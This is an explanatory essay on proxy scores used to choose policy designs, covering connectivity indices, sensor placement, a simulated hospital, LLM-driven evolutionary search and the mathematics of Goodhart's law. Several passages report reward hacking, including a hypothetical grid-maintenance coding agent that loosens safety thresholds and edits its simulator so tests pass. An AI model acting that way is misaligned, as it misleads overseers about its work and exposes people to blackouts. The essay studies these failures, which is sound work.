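# Proxy Evaluators for Policy Designs: How Optimised Scores Go Wrong and Whose Values They Carry

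## How a computed score comes to choose a policy

A proxy evaluator is a computable score that stands in for a goal too slow, expensive or contested to measure directly. Conservation planners, city engineers and researchers use such scores to rank policy designs. A policy design is a concrete candidate plan or rule, such as a map of habitat to restore, a set of sites for air-quality sensors or a formula for paying hospitals. The true objective is what those responsible want the policy to achieve, judged by a stated set of values. A habitat plan might aim to have frogs still breeding in a valley fifty years from now, but the score the planner can compute this week is derived from a map.

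The choice itself comes out of a loop. A person or a program proposes designs, and a computer scores each of them. Designs that break a planner constraint (a condition every design must meet, such as a budget or a site that has to stay in the plan) drop out. The best scorers survive, the next round of proposals builds on them, and the loop repeats until the scores stop rising or the money runs out. If $F$ is the set of designs tried that satisfy the constraints, and $P(d)$ is the proxy's value for design $d$, the loop returns

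$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{d \in F} P(d).$$

The true objective does not appear in that formula. It influences the outcome only through whatever relation it has to $P$. The loop relies more heavily on that relation as optimisation pressure grows, that is, as it selects the best from a larger number of candidates.

### Three cases

Habitat on farmland is often scattered among fields, and the true objective is wildlife that persists alongside working farms. The model in *An integrated multi-scale framework for economically feasible landscape connectivity* chooses where to restore habitat by maximising a connectivity index, a measure of how easily organisms could move among habitat patches. It does so under the constraint that no farm's net present value (its future earnings, discounted to today) may fall by more than a set fraction. The index depends on the amount and arrangement of habitat, not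 on whether animals use the new links. *Habitat connectivity in agricultural landscapes improving multi-functionality of constructed wetlands* (2022) ranks sites for artificial wetlands by how well they would connect amphibian habitat, and explicitly assumes that amphibians will find such wetlands suitable.

A city planning a monitoring network would like to know the pollution on every street but can afford only a few dozen sensors. The usual proxy for a good layout is reconstruction error, the gap between the full pollution field and the estimate made from those sensors. *Optimal Sensor Placement via Graph-constrained Flow Matching* (2026) states the general task as choosing the $k$ locations that minimise the expected error of a fixed reconstruction method. In practice, an average over sample signals replaces the expectation. The number $k$ is fixed, and in one version existing sensors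 must stay where they are. But a city usually wants the map so that it can issue warnings in time or reduce illness. A plain average error doesn't account for how many people breathe the air where the estimate is poor, or for conditions missing from the sample signals.

The hospital case adds care teams that react to the policy. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim, where an administrator's rules set financial incentives, capacity and bonuses. Simulated care teams respond to these rules, for instance by recording a case as more complex than it is to raise the payment (up-coding), or by turning costly patients away. A language model rewrites the rules, and the simulator scores each version. The true objective would be something like healthy patients, open access and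 a solvent hospital. In the "mixed" version of the search, the proxy is a return based on funds and reputation, minus penalties for harms such as unsafe waits, up-coding and rejected patients, and for results that vary between runs. Patients' health therefore affects the score only through reputation and the penalties, if at all. The search can edit only a fixed list of fields, which excludes the audit rules. The care teams follow set behavioural formulas, with no real clinicians involved, and Wang and colleagues say that nobody has calibrated the model for clinical use.

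### Why planners score a stand-in

The most obvious reason to use a computed score is time, since policymakers deciding what to restore this year cannot wait to see which species survive the century. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (2026) therefore uses an index of the share of species expected to persist in the long run. It raises the fraction of each species' habitat that remains to a fixed power and treats the result as a probability of persistence. This gives policymakers an estimate of the distant outcome now, but they have to trust the formula.

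Other outcomes can be observed quickly, but only once. A city cannot run the same Tuesday's traffic through two signal plans, whereas a simulator can replay identical trips as often as an analyst likes. When people disagree about goals, a score at least requires someone to write down how much an hour of waiting counts against a pound of cost, though the weights may still be wrong.

Automated search is another reason to use a computed score, because a program that compares thousands of designs has to score each one quickly. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the documentation for a commercial search system, recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes or less. It also rules out problems in which a person has to judge each solution by hand. Under those limits, a search could not score designs by public consultation or a ten-year field trial.

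Optimising a proxy can be worthwhile. In *Sensor Placement for Urban Traffic Interpolation* (2026), replacing Berlin's existing traffic sensors with a well-placed set cut the error in estimating city-wide traffic by roughly half. That gain is measured on the proxy, but halving the error would rarely make the estimates less useful for any purpose.

### From integer programs to language models

The simplest search is greedy. The wetland study computes its connectivity index for the current landscape, adds the candidate wetland that would raise the index most, and repeats. Greedy search is quick and easy to explain, but it can miss pairs of sites that add little to the index separately but a lot together.

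Integer programming searches directly for the best-scoring combination of restorations. Each possible restoration becomes a yes-or-no variable, and the budget becomes an inequality. *Optimizing the ecological connectivity of landscapes with generalized flow models and preprocessing* (2021) formulates habitat restoration under a budget this way. When the solver finishes, it can prove that no permitted plan scores higher, but this does not prove that the plan is best by any other measure.

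A search for the best-scoring design may not finish in reasonable time. In *Placing Green Bridges Optimally for Robust Habitat Reconnection*, Ellmies and Fluschnik (2026) studied how to place wildlife crossings so that every habitat stays connected even if one of its patches becomes unavailable, with some crossings fixed in advance and a cap on total cost. They proved the problem NP-hard even when no habitat has more than four patches, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Planners facing such problems often use heuristics. *Data-driven Optimal Sensor Placement for Aerosol Monitoring in the UK* (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate layouts and creates new ones from those that score better.

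Language models have changed what the loop can propose. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025), evolves computer programs instead of lists of sites. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the higher scorers become the parents of the next generation. A payment rule or a placement procedure is also a program, so the method carries over to policy with little change. Medi-Sim's search runs on an open-source system of the same design.

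The number of model calls can understate how much pressure such a search puts on the score. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of calls to a language model, but Georgiev and colleagues mostly used it to evolve programs that themselves search for good solutions, each with a fixed time budget of, say, 100 seconds. One call could therefore set off a search through millions of candidates, all ranked by the same score.

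This method is now used outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in electricity-grid optimisation, delivery routing and the prediction of natural-disaster risk, and in July 2026 InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reported that any Google Cloud customer could run it. Google supplies the language models, the database of programs and the machinery for writing prompts, but customers must provide the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

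The evaluator must return a number without human intervention, and it should always give the same candidate the same number. The number may come from a direct calculation, a performance test, a simulation or other surrogate, or a check on fresh data. If experts can compare two solutions but cannot write a formula, Google Cloud suggests collecting their choices between pairs, fitting a statistical model to those choices, and using the model to score candidates. Those experts' preferences then guide the whole search.

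The score must also rise whenever the solution gets better. This is nearly automatic when the score is a running time, but it is the whole difficulty in scoring a policy. The loop cannot check this requirement because it receives only the score, and users may not know their own goal well enough to check it either. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who, over many months of working with AlphaEvolve, discovered hidden constraints in what they wanted.

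The advice on constraints conflicts. One page of the documentation tells users to make correctness a hard gate, separate from the reward, and calls this the primary defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties, since partial credit for near misses helps guide the search. Both approaches are sensible for code. In a policy search, a hard gate on a legal minimum excludes any plan that falls short of it, whereas a small enough soft penalty can let such a plan win by scoring well elsewhere.

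*SimTIO* (Li and Ke, 2026) uses hard constraints. Its language-model agents refine traffic plans, which a simulator scores by the time vehicles lose on ten congested road segments. A plan qualifies only if, among other conditions, it raises delay across the whole network by no more than 1% and lost time on neighbouring roads by no more than 5%. If no plan qualifies, the streets stay as they are. Li and Ke also report simulated carbon dioxide emissions, but these do not affect which plan is selected.

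### Goodhart's remark and its descendants

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for what can go wrong, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to target the monetary aggregate that had shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976, and a bibliography from the bank lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law*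 (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader and more pessimistic version in the same years. He argued that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more it attracts corruption and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. The sentence most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009).

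Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's but less precise. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, yet the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart was writing about a statistical regularity, the link between something a bank could steer and something it cared about. On this reading, the law applies only to targets that stand in for something else, and every design in the propose-and-score loop is scored against such a target.

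### Three faults that look alike

Goodhart's law often does not apply when a score gives disappointing results, though people cite it whenever this happens. Suppose a district builds the wetlands that a connectivity index ranked highest, and the frog population still declines.

A higher score on the index may never have gone with more frogs, even among ordinary plans that nobody had tuned to it. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, give an unusually clear example of this problem from software. They wanted programs that solve large logic puzzles, and in one deliberately weak set-up they scored candidates by the share of puzzles solved at a size of 320 variables. The starting program could already solve most puzzles with 453 variables, so its score had little room to rise. After 62 new designs the largest size solved was still 453, although no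 candidate had exploited a loophole. Comparing the score with the goal on a few existing programs would have revealed the problem before the search began, and the remedy was a better score.

Alternatively, the index may have tracked frogs well across the ordinary plans used as reference designs but stopped doing so among the winners. That is a Goodhart failure, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking when an optimised system produces it. Georgiev and colleagues met it repeatedly and named it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a quantity to stay positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at a finite set of points. Such a test is adequate for most functions that a mathematician would write down, but a strong search can find functions that pass at every tested point and break the rule in between. Comparing score and goal on ordinary examples gives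 no warning of this, because the failure occurs in designs that did not exist until the search produced them.

People can cause the same failure without a clever search. In Campbell's version, the mechanism is a strategic response, meaning that the people a policy governs change their behaviour because of how it measures or pays them. In Goodhart's account, the authorities may also change their own conduct in order to report success. A poor score and a strategic response can make each other worse. At Medi-Sim's middle incentive setting, the teams' performance score was negatively related to patients' true health even without a bonus for the score, and larger bonuses worsened the relation.

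Alternatively, the index may have worked as intended. The plan's sponsors may have wanted habitat for newts and got it, while the people mourning the frogs wanted something else. Medi-Sim provides a clearer example, in which a search set to maximise profit raised both the hospital's funds and its up-coding. Wang and colleagues treat this as a demonstration of reward hacking, which it is if the true objective is good care. If the owner wanted money, the score was accurate, and patients and insurers are objecting to the owner's objective. Conservation has less stark examples. *Different Data for Different Goals* solved several site-selection problems over one sagebrush landscape, using different goals and input maps, and compared the selected sites. Two groups who favour different goals there could accept every number in both scores and still want different land restored.

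## Mathematical results on selecting by a proxy

Suppose a planner scores 1,000 designs, keeps the highest scorer and only later learns how good it is. The simplest model of this choice treats the proxy as the true value plus an error:

$$M = G + e.$$

Here $M$ is a design's score and $G$ is its true value. $G$ and $e$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is a decent proxy by most standards, because it has no bias and its correlation with the true value is about 0.71.

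The best of the 1,000 scores averages about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of a score. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is luck. The gap between score and true value would be about 1.1 with ten candidates and about 3.4 with a million. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even when noise is the proxy's only flaw, because picking the highest score selects partly for favourable errors.

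The curse causes disappointment more than bad choices. In this model the best of a million designs really is better than the best of a thousand, so a planner who can search harder should do so. The planner can also correct the inflated score with Bayes' rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome. Bayes' rule shrinks each score towards the average, and shrinks noisier scores more. If every score is equally noisy, the same design still ranks first. If not, the order can change. A design that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while a design that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 2.0 and is the better choice.

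Selection also weakens the correlation between score and true value among the selected designs. The correlation is 0.71 across all designs but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth, because those designs have similar scores and differ mostly in how much of the score is luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. A score that barely ranks the finalists may still have been useful for finding them.

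### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution has thin tails, so very large errors almost never occur. A real proxy may instead score most designs about right and a few very inaccurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed this case for true values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The best possible design ($G = 1$) scores above a threshold $m$ if its error exceeds $m - 1$, while the worst ($G = 0$) needs an error above $m$. The threshold is useful to the extent that the best design is more likely to pass it.

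With normal errors, the good design's advantage grows without limit as the bar rises. With exponential errors, whose probability falls by the same proportion for every extra unit of size, the advantage stays constant. Raising the bar then removes good and bad designs at the same rate, and the survivors' average true value stops rising. With power-law errors, the advantage itself fades. If the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks like $x^{-2.5}$, the good design is

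$$\left(\frac{m}{m-1}\right)^{2.5}$$

times as likely to clear the bar. That is 5.7 times at $m = 2$, 1.3 times at $m = 10$ and 1.03 times at $m = 100$. An error big enough to carry a design past 100 would have done so whatever the design was worth.

In the power-law case, expected true value therefore rises at first and then falls back to the average of all designs as the score threshold increases. Over some range of thresholds, the correlation between score and true value among high scorers is negative, because a worse design needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a high level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level.

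The outcome depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1. An extremely high score then nearly always indicates an extremely good design.

These results also suggest a limit on how selective to be. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is $\rho$, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping roughly the top half, and at 0.99, the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any policy score could reach that, but the rule reflects the unfavourable case of a bounded goal and a power-law error. In an example where both had power-law tails, selection became harmful only when it kept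 about one candidate in four million.

Heavy-tailed errors can arise without random noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has shown them. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a model that was correct except for one parameter, which was off by a factor of ten and so understated the drift. The scores had a 0.8 correlation with true value, but the top-scoring version had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They present this toy case as only suggestive, but policy simulators also contain estimated parameters.

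Many policy scores have a ceiling, but their errors can still be extreme, because a plan with an ordinary score can have a catastrophic result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that in such cases the danger depends less on the proxy than on how bad the worst designs can be.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

These results mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and classifies the possible outcomes by how the expected true value changes as the planner demands ever higher scores.

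| Case | Expected true value as the bar rises | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative among survivors | Heavy-tailed true value, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, although the correlation among survivors goes to zero | True value and error jointly normal, with true value varying more |
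| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential true value, with a power-law error that tends to be larger where true value is lower |

The meaning of "strong" changed between papers. In 2024 it meant that further selection did harm, so the power-law example above counted as strong. Under the 2025 definitions that example is weak, because true value falls only to its average.

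For the benign case, let $a$ be the variance of the true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ the covariance between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that for a high bar $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

The fraction is one half when true value and error have equal variances and no covariance, as in the example of the 1,000 designs. The numerator $a + c$ is the covariance between true value and score. It is always positive if true value varies more than the error does, so in that case true value keeps rising with the bar, even when the error depends on true value.

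Dependence matters much more when the error has a heavy tail. In the strong case, expected true value shrinks like $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ now sets how quickly the tail thins. Surprisingly, a lighter power-law tail makes it shrink faster. In this case, the worst designs have the largest errors, so selecting for high scores favours bad designs. A planner should therefore worry most about a proxy that is least reliable for the most harmful plans. Checking only how often large errors occur would miss this problem.

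All four definitions describe the limit as the bar rises as far as it can. A search compares only a finite number of designs, so in a weak or strong case it may stop while true value is still rising.

### Four mechanisms

The shape of an error's tail doesn't show what caused the error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause such errors, and they often occur together.

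*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise in the proxy, which also causes the optimizer's curse. A city that tests 1,000 sensor layouts on one winter's pollution records will tend to choose a layout that fits that winter's random variation.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes designs into a range where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The planner may have fitted too simple a formula, leaving out terms that become important at the extremes, or the world itself may behave differently there. For example, a health ministry might reward hospitals for filling more of their beds, because at ordinary levels a fuller hospital treats more patients for the same money. But close to full occupancy, emergency patients have nowhere to go, and more data from half-full hospitals would not reveal this problem. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional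 and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Suppose a habitat score equals true value plus some flaw, and landowners know the flaw. They can offer plots that exploit it and that they were happy to give up anyway. The planner, selecting by score, then favours those plots, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even weak selection by the landowners can be enough to cause this. Incentives create a related problem that they call the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India. The authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Up-coding in the simulated hospital is this type of strategic response.

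*Causal* Goodhart happens when the planner's own action changes the relation between proxy and goal. It can occur without noise or an opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an authority that uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If it builds many in one area, the windmills slow the wind and the original measurements no longer apply.

A proxy and the goal can also share a cause without the proxy affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned scores for language-model answers, describes a score that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for that score yields longer answers that are no better.

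Medical statisticians call the worst version of this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a quick measurement that stands in for a patient's eventual outcome. A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates positively with good outcomes and still make outcomes worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death, but the drugs increased the number of deaths.

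The same thing can happen to a habitat policy. Wet ground might give a valley both well-connected ponds and plenty of frogs. Digging channels across dry ground would then raise the connectivity index without helping the frogs, and might kill some. A policy can also do harm other than through the surrogate. If better links add 20 frogs but the machinery that builds them kills 30, the valley ends up with 10 fewer.

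The paradox can arise even if links help frogs on average and the policy does nothing except build links. Imagine 100 valleys. In 90 of them, a new link would add ten frogs. In the other ten, it would let in predatory fish and the valley would lose ten frogs. The average effect of a link is a gain of eight frogs, and if links were scattered at random, the valleys with links would tend to have more frogs. But suppose land is cheap only in the ten valleys where links do harm, so the programme builds there. Connectivity rises and 100 frogs disappear. No correlation between links and frogs, however strong, could have ruled this out. The planner needed to know the effect of adding links in the places where this policy would add them.

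### A guarantee based on correlation

Planners usually justify a proxy by its correlation with the goal on familiar cases. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this practice by calling a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. For a one-off choice among plans, the reference designs take the place of the base policy. The proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong on all other cases.

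They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A design that falls short of its proxy score but still does at least as well as the base policy does not count. They note that an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy admitted only rescaled copies of the true reward, which does not help someone who cannot measure the true reward.

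Correlation on the reference designs does give a lower bound on true gain, provided the search stays close to those designs. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved a tight version. It follows from a few lines of algebra. Rescale $M$ and $G$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the reference designs. True value then splits into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder $Z$:

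$$G = rM + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, Z.$$

The remainder also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is uncorrelated with $M$. (It need not be independent of $M$, which would be a much stronger assumption.)

Now suppose a search picks designs with different frequencies from the process that produced the reference designs. Let $w$ be the ratio of each design's new frequency to its old one. Let $\Delta_M$ and $\Delta_G$ be the chosen designs' average score and average true value. Since both averages are 0 for the reference designs, these are the gains from searching, and

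$$\Delta_G = r\Delta_M + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wZ].$$

Only the last term can do unexpected harm. Because $Z$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with $M$, replacing $w$ with $w - 1 - \Delta_M M$ leaves that term unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two quantities by their typical sizes, then shows that the average of $wZ$ cannot fall below $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_M^2}$. The result is

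$$\Delta_G \;\ge\; r\Delta_M - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_M^2}.$$

The chi-squared distance $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the reference designs. It is 0 when the search picks each design exactly as often as the reference process does, and it grows as the search concentrates on fewer or rarer designs. Drawing evenly from half of the reference designs gives a distance of 1, and drawing evenly from a fifth gives 4.

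A proxy with $r = 0.8$ might pass half of the reference designs (a score of +1) and fail the rest (−1). Choosing at random among the designs that pass raises the average score by one standard deviation, at a distance of 1. The second square root is then zero, so the guaranteed true gain is 0.8.

Now suppose the search returns only two-fifths of the passing designs, perhaps because they are easier to find. The proxy gain is still 1, but the distance is 4, and the bound becomes $0.8 - 0.6\sqrt{3}$, or about −0.24. Passing designs are still good on average, but the ones the search returns may be bad. With a better proxy, at $r = 0.95$, the same search has a guaranteed gain of about 0.41. The original bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is looser, giving 0.5 and −0.25 for the two searches at $r = 0.8$.

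The guarantee is extremely conservative because it has to hold for every remainder that fits the correlation. A search that always returns the best of 1,000 equally common designs has a distance of 999. For the noisy proxy with a correlation of 0.71, the bound is then about −20 standard deviations, although the expected gain with independent normal errors was 2.3. The bound is this low because it allows for nearly all of the proxy's error being in the one design that wins, which is similar to what happens when an evaluator has a loophole.

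There is no guarantee if the search reaches designs that the reference process never produces, yet finding such designs is often the reason for using an automated search. Laidlaw and colleagues respond by subtracting from the score, during optimisation, a penalty for distance from the reference process. They tried this in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case bound itself. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that neither their bound nor their penalty ensures an improvement, but if the bound for a particular policy is above zero, true reward must have risen.

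### Capable optimisers and incomplete objectives

Staying near familiar designs means giving up some of what a powerful search could find. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to specify to search beyond those designs safely.

Marklund and colleagues model a designer who writes down a proxy before the optimiser learns how the world works. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the optimiser reaches them. The optimiser then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy that maximises the proxy. They compare the result with two benchmarks. The first is the best policy someone could choose without knowing the environment or the goal. Such a policy is like a robot with random controls, which falls over and does little harm. The second is the result of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal, which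 they expect to be much worse because the optimiser would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these benchmarks.

They proved that a proxy which keeps the expected result above the threshold must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2\right)$$

bits of information about the true objective. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with these chances of heads, a standard measure of how different they are. $\overline{V}$ and $\overline{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of true value when the optimiser pursues an arbitrary goal. For each outcome, consider the chance that a capable optimiser could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such chance is $p$. It appears because the designer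 cannot just describe one good outcome, which may turn out to be unreachable. The proxy has to contain a contingency plan that covers roughly $1/p$ of them.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout. A designer could patch this loophole, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

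The theorem needs strong assumptions. The true values of different outcomes must be independent and follow the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of a similar one. These values must also be unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. A second theorem lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Habitat maps violate this assumption. Two maps that differ by one pond have nearly the same value to frogs, and because values change gradually from map to map, the maps don't divide into independent groups.

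The size of the requirement also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-goal benchmark is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The requirement is impractical only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. If the designer already knows of an outcome that is almost certainly attainable, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits.

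Their converse result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisers. The optimiser maximises $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, where $\lambda$ represents optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ will together beat the uninformed benchmark. The theorem assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and it requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value once the environment and goal are known. It proves only that a suitable proxy and $\lambda$ exist. It gives no method for finding the right $\lambda$, and the proxy a planner already has may not be one that works. These theorems also do not cover a planner who revises the proxy as results come in, which Marklund and colleagues regard as a promising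 way to avoid the problem.

### Missing measurements

None of these theorems settles whether a particular connectivity index or reconstruction error is safe to optimise. Each depends on quantities that must be measured, and the most important are hard to measure on ordinary designs.

A small validation sample can miss the tail of a proxy's error. If a proxy greatly overrates one design in 10,000, a check on 100 field sites will almost certainly miss the problem, but a search through a million similar designs will encounter about 100 such errors and rank them near the top. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which kinds of task have heavy-tailed errors.

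The correlation $r$ is easier to estimate but depends on the choice of reference designs. An index might track wildlife closely across landscapes ranging from car parks to old forest, yet barely distinguish between five sensible restoration plans for the same valley. The planner is choosing among those five plans, so the correlation across them is the one that matters. Liu and colleagues had to try several values of $r$ in their experiments, and they say that no principled method exists for choosing the best one. The value of $r$ also depends on whose objective counts, since the same proxy can have a high $r$ for one group and a low $r$ for another.

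A negative bound means that the correlation and the distance are not enough to rule out failure, but it is not evidence that the design will fail. Further evidence about the design could still rule failure out. For a habitat index, that evidence has to come from measuring the index and counting the animals in the same places.

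## Field data on habitat connectivity indices

Habitat connectivity can be structural or functional. Structural connectivity is the physical layout, such as the size of habitat patches and the gaps between them. Functional connectivity also depends on how a particular species behaves, since a road that stops a newt may not stop a butterfly. Measuring functional connectivity requires tracking, trapping or genetic samples. Planners rarely have those for a whole region, so they usually compute a structural index from a land-cover map.

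Keeley, Beier and Jenness describe 35 connectivity metrics in *Connectivity metrics for conservation planning and monitoring*, and Beger and co-authors report that there is no scientific consensus on which to use. Two of the most common are the integral index of connectivity (IIC) and the probability of connectivity (PC). Many older network metrics can rise when habitat breaks into more pieces. According to *Representing connectivity*, IIC and PC avoid this problem.

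### The two formulas

Both indices add up a contribution from every pair of patches, including each patch paired with itself:

$$\mathrm{IIC} = \frac{1}{A_L^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{a_i a_j}{1+nl_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{A_L^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_i a_j\, p^*_{ij}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the areas of patches $i$ and $j$, and $A_L$ is the area of the whole landscape, including non-habitat land. In IIC, $nl_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest route between two patches. It is 0 for a patch paired with itself, and a pair with no route between them adds nothing to the index. The planner decides what counts as a link, usually by setting a maximum distance.

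PC replaces the count of links with a probability. $p^*_{ij}$ is the chance of getting from $i$ to $j by the best route. The chance for a route is the product of the chances for its steps. If a frog has a 0.1 chance of crossing directly, but a 0.5 chance of reaching a pond halfway and a 0.5 chance of going on from there, $p^*_{ij}$ is 0.25. From a patch to itself, the chance is 1. PC is therefore the chance that two random points on the map both land in habitat and that the species can get from one to the other.

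The crossing probabilities are rarely measured. *Past and Present in the Ecological Connectivity of Protected Areas* uses the common formula $e^{-\alpha d_{ij}}$, in which the probability falls exponentially with the distance $d_{ij}$ between patches and $\alpha$ sets the rate. It calculates its metrics for five dispersal distances between 1 and 9 kilometres. *Land Use and Climate Change Accelerate the Loss of Habitat*, on Reeves's pheasant in China, bases its distances of 500 and 1,000 metres on the birds' recorded movements over a week.

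### What an optimiser would buy

Take a landscape of 100 hectares with two unlinked patches of 10 hectares each. Only the pairs of a patch with itself count, so

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{10^2 + 10^2}{100^2} = 0.02.$$

A corridor that the species crosses with probability 0.5 adds $2 \times 10 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 100$ to the numerator and raises PC to 0.03. Adding 4.14 hectares to one of the patches, with no corridor, has the same effect, because $14.14^2 + 10^2$ is also about 300. PC can rise without any new link because a patch itself counts as a space where connectivity occurs in both indices, according to the website of Conefor, the free program that computes them.

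Now suppose the species crosses the corridor with probability 0.03, which is roughly what the exponential formula gives if its dispersal distance is a fifth as long. The corridor then raises PC only to 0.0206, and 0.3 hectares of extra habitat would raise it by the same amount.

Suppose also that the corridor costs as much as restoring 2 hectares, and that the strip itself does not count as habitat.

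| Purchase | PC if crossing probability is 0.5 | PC if crossing probability is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| The corridor | 0.0300 | 0.0206 |
| 2 hectares added to one patch | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| 2 hectares as a new, isolated patch | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |

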